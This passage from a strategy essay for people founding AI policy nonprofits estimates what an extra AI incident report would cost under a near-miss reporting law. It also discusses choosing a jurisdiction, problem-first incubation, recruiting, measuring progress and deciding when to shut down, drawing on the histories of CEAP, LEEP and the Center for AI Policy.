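| Share of credit | 25% | 10% | 50% | Names of sponsors, but not how much each did |
| Years brought forward | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | None |
| Extra incidents reported per year | 10 | 5 | 30 | Only incidents that became public |
| Expected extra reports | 1 | 0.0125 | 24 | – |
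| Cost per extra report | $500,000 | $40 million | About $21,000 | – |

The central guesses give 0.2 × 0.25 × 2 × 10 = 1 extra report. The pessimistic and optimistic costs differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. When LEEP varied the most influential guess in its Malawi model, the cost went from $14 to $48.

The central guess may also be too pessimistic. If the two years count only the time that the group itself added, the credit shouldn't be divided again, and the guess would be four extra reports at $125,000 each.

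A report is also useful only if someone acts on it. Suppose one report in 50 leads the state or another developer to prevent an incident that would have cost $20 million. Each report is then worth $400,000 on average, a little less than it cost. If one in ten does, each is worth $2 million, four times its cost. There are no data on how many reports lead to such prevention. Founders who care mainly about catastrophes would need to estimate the chance that a report prevents one, which is even more speculative.

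The number of years a campaign would bring a law forward is especially doubtful in California, where the Governor has already published a recommendation to expand incident reporting. If the state would act within six months anyway, a successful campaign brings the law forward by only half a year. With the other central guesses unchanged, each extra report would cost $2 million. The tobacco campaigners had the same problem in Mongolia, where the government was likely to raise the tax without them. Because public alarm makes a law easier to pass, it also makes any one group's help less necessary.

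Founders can use an estimate this loose to compare similar options. If they are choosing between two states for the same law, the unknown value of a report is roughly the same in both and cancels out. They only need to judge where they are more likely to win, how many reports each state would receive, and how long each would otherwise wait for the law. The estimate is too loose for donors to judge whether incident reporting is a better use of money than work on lead paint.

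### Choosing a jurisdiction and an ask

Founders should probably look for an official who has legal power over developers and a task to finish. The deadline for California's audit criteria creates such a task. New York's new office and the ministers working on Britain's cyber bill may have others. A country where nobody works on AI policy may have no power over any frontier developer, even if it appeals to founders for the reasons that led LEEP to Malawi.

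According to Moses, California bills usually take effect the following January, so a bill introduced in early 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. By then, a typical one-year seed grant would have run out. An urgency clause can bring a law into force sooner but needs a two-thirds vote. A Justice Department task force that targets state AI laws may also challenge binding safety requirements. Helping an agency carry out an existing law avoids most of these delays.

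After CEAP, Bonde was optimistic about aid projects that have a clear problem, a clear solution and people with their own reasons to want the problem solved. Near-miss reporting meets these conditions fairly well. The state doesn't hear about some serious incidents, it could fix this by changing a definition, and officials and at least one large developer have said that the law should go further. A general call for safer AI identifies a problem only vaguely and lacks the other two conditions.

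### An incubation round that starts from problems

Some founders will know which problem they want to work on but not what to ask for. The animal round that Ambitious Impact (AIM) plans for 2027 could be a model for them. AIM says its researchers will mostly recommend problems and leave the founders to find solutions. The researchers are assessing more than 100 problems. Their criteria include how large the potential benefit is, whether the opposition can be overcome, whether governments enforce existing rules, and whether there are already several plausible solutions.

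The main programme runs from 1 February to 5 April 2027. Founders then submit a plan for exploring the problem instead of a request for seed money, and spend three months meeting the people involved and testing ideas. They continue to receive a stipend, plus a grant for costs such as flights and contractors. Seed funding is available from July, though anyone who already knows what to build can apply earlier. The team will encourage founders to spend several weeks in San Francisco, so that experienced people can criticise their ideas while they are still easy to change.

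AIM made the change because animal welfare has far fewer well-tested solutions that nobody else is pursuing than global health does. AI governance is in much the same position. With three months of exploration, CEAP's founders might have learned why cash-benchmarking was so hard to turn into a rule before they recommended it to anyone. This would also have been cheap. Stipends for two founders over three months total £11,400 at the £1,900 monthly rate offered to the February 2026 cohort, before travel and other expenses.

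The design could also make a familiar problem worse. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Six Ways Your Charity Startup Might Fail* advises founders to pick a proven idea, because first-time founders are unlikely to manage well enough to make up for a poor one. It also warns against researching for too long. CEAP, in effect, explored for a year and a half and never found a request that worked. AIM's version of this exploration has a deadline, though, and founders don't have to defend a public position while they look.

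There are no results yet. AIM offers the Shrimp Welfare Project as an example of what founders can do with a neglected problem. Its co-founder Aaron Boddy, who is helping to run the round, had not thought much about shrimp before joining the programme in 2021. The charity now supplies dozens of producers in nine countries with equipment that stuns shrimp before slaughter. But it is one success, chosen by the organisation that incubated it. An AI version would have to fit its three months around the legislative year, or founders might finish exploring just after the deadline for new bills.

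### Whom to recruit

The kind of founder a charity needs depends on what it is asking policymakers to do. Ambitious Impact now seeks specialists for its foreign aid and salt charities. It said in a reply under *Introducing the Specialist Founder Track of Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program* that it would most likely pair each specialist with a generalist, but was open to two specialists or a single founder.

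In an AI group that wants to improve reporting rules, one founder could be a specialist who has drafted legislation or worked in the relevant agency. The other would need to understand AI incidents well enough to classify them. The Center for AI Policy had experienced congressional staff by the end but still lacked technical expertise, so political experience alone isn't enough.

Such people may be hard to find and keep. Since working on the Carnegie report about SB 53, one member of Ziosi's writing group has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, two have joined Coefficient Giving and one has joined Anthropic. An adviser to the report now works at OpenAI. A new nonprofit would compete for staff with the regulator, the funders and the companies. Founders who can't recruit a specialist might get much of the benefit from a part-time adviser, especially while deciding what to ask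 for.

Charity Entrepreneurship recommends a trial, such as a short consultancy, before two people announce they are co-founding an organization. It considers the wrong partner worse than none. The Policy Entrepreneurship Network lost a co-founder within months and the Center for AI Policy lost two early team members, so the advice is sensible for political groups too. The evidence is one-sided, though, because people write more often about partnerships that break down than about those that work.

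### What to measure in the first year

Counts of early and late steps can differ widely. By the end of 2025, LEEP had completed 33 paint studies, but only three repeat studies had found that lead paint's market share had fallen by more than half. A donor who saw only one of these numbers would get a very different impression depending on which it was.

An AI group could publish a similar list, with each step defined before the work begins. For near-miss reporting, the steps might be a published study of incidents, an official agreeing that there is a gap, draft wording, a bill or agency proposal that includes it, adoption, and the first report under the new rule. In the first year, a team can control whether it finishes the study and how good it is, but it should tell donors that it can't control adoption.

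The number of meetings is a poor measure of progress because a determined team can hold almost any number of them. Andrea reports that ControlAI went from briefing about 50 lawmakers in Canada and Germany to more than 100 in two months, with one staff member in each country. García Martínez looks instead for actions that require some commitment from the lawmaker, such as introducing a colleague, sponsoring an event in Parliament or taking a public position.

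Even politicians' public support may not last. Membership of the Conservative Environment Network, one of the campaigns that lgonza compared with ControlAI, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. A founder who spends two years recruiting supporters in parliament should check how many are likely to keep their seats.

CEAP's plans with officials kept stalling, which suggests that a better early measure of progress is whether officials do what they agree to do. A team could record each commitment and its deadline, then count how many officials follow through. If ten officials promise to send a draft to a colleague and one does, the team has learned more than it would from ten more friendly meetings.

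### When to stop

Advice on how long founders should persist is mixed. Charity Entrepreneurship says that an organisation can hardly keep up its momentum without major progress in six to twelve months, but also that founding one usually takes three to five years. Bonde thought that five to eight years of effort might have changed CEAP's results. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous forum post, raises the concern that effective altruists have become too ready to praise people for quitting. It cites the 538 karma, a score based on readers' votes, that CEAP's announcement received. The author was far from certain, and the announcement's popularity doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

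Founders can reconcile some of this advice by deciding separately when to drop a request and when to close the organisation. A team might agree at the start to change its request or jurisdiction if no official with power over the matter has completed a promised step within 12 months, and to close if a second request fails in the same way. A bill that is still moving deserves an exception until the legislative session ends. The exact periods are a matter of judgement, but they are easier to choose before anyone has spent a year on the campaign.

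This rule doesn't suit a group that is preparing for a crisis, because it can learn very little from a lack of progress. The Center for AI Policy stopped work about a year before Congress began to consider similar ideas. For such a group, the cost of staying open matters most. Suppose there is a one in three chance each year that politicians will suddenly want a finished proposal. A group with money for one year has a 33% chance of being open when that happens, compared with 80% for a group with money for four years. So two people with a well-drafted bill may be more useful than ten who run out of money, if the two can keep enough contacts to get the bill read.

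Survivorship bias makes patience look better than it is. SRADev worked on lead paint in Nigeria for 14 years before the government signed a regulation, so its persistence now seems wise. Groups that spent 14 years on a campaign and lost are much harder to find. Closing early is also hard to judge, because nobody can observe what CEAP would have achieved in its fifth year.

A group that closes can save its successors some time. The Center for Effective Aid Policy wrote private notes for development professionals on the strengths and weaknesses of the requests it had tried. A former staff member of the Center for AI Policy compiled its internal documents for anyone who wants to start a similar group.
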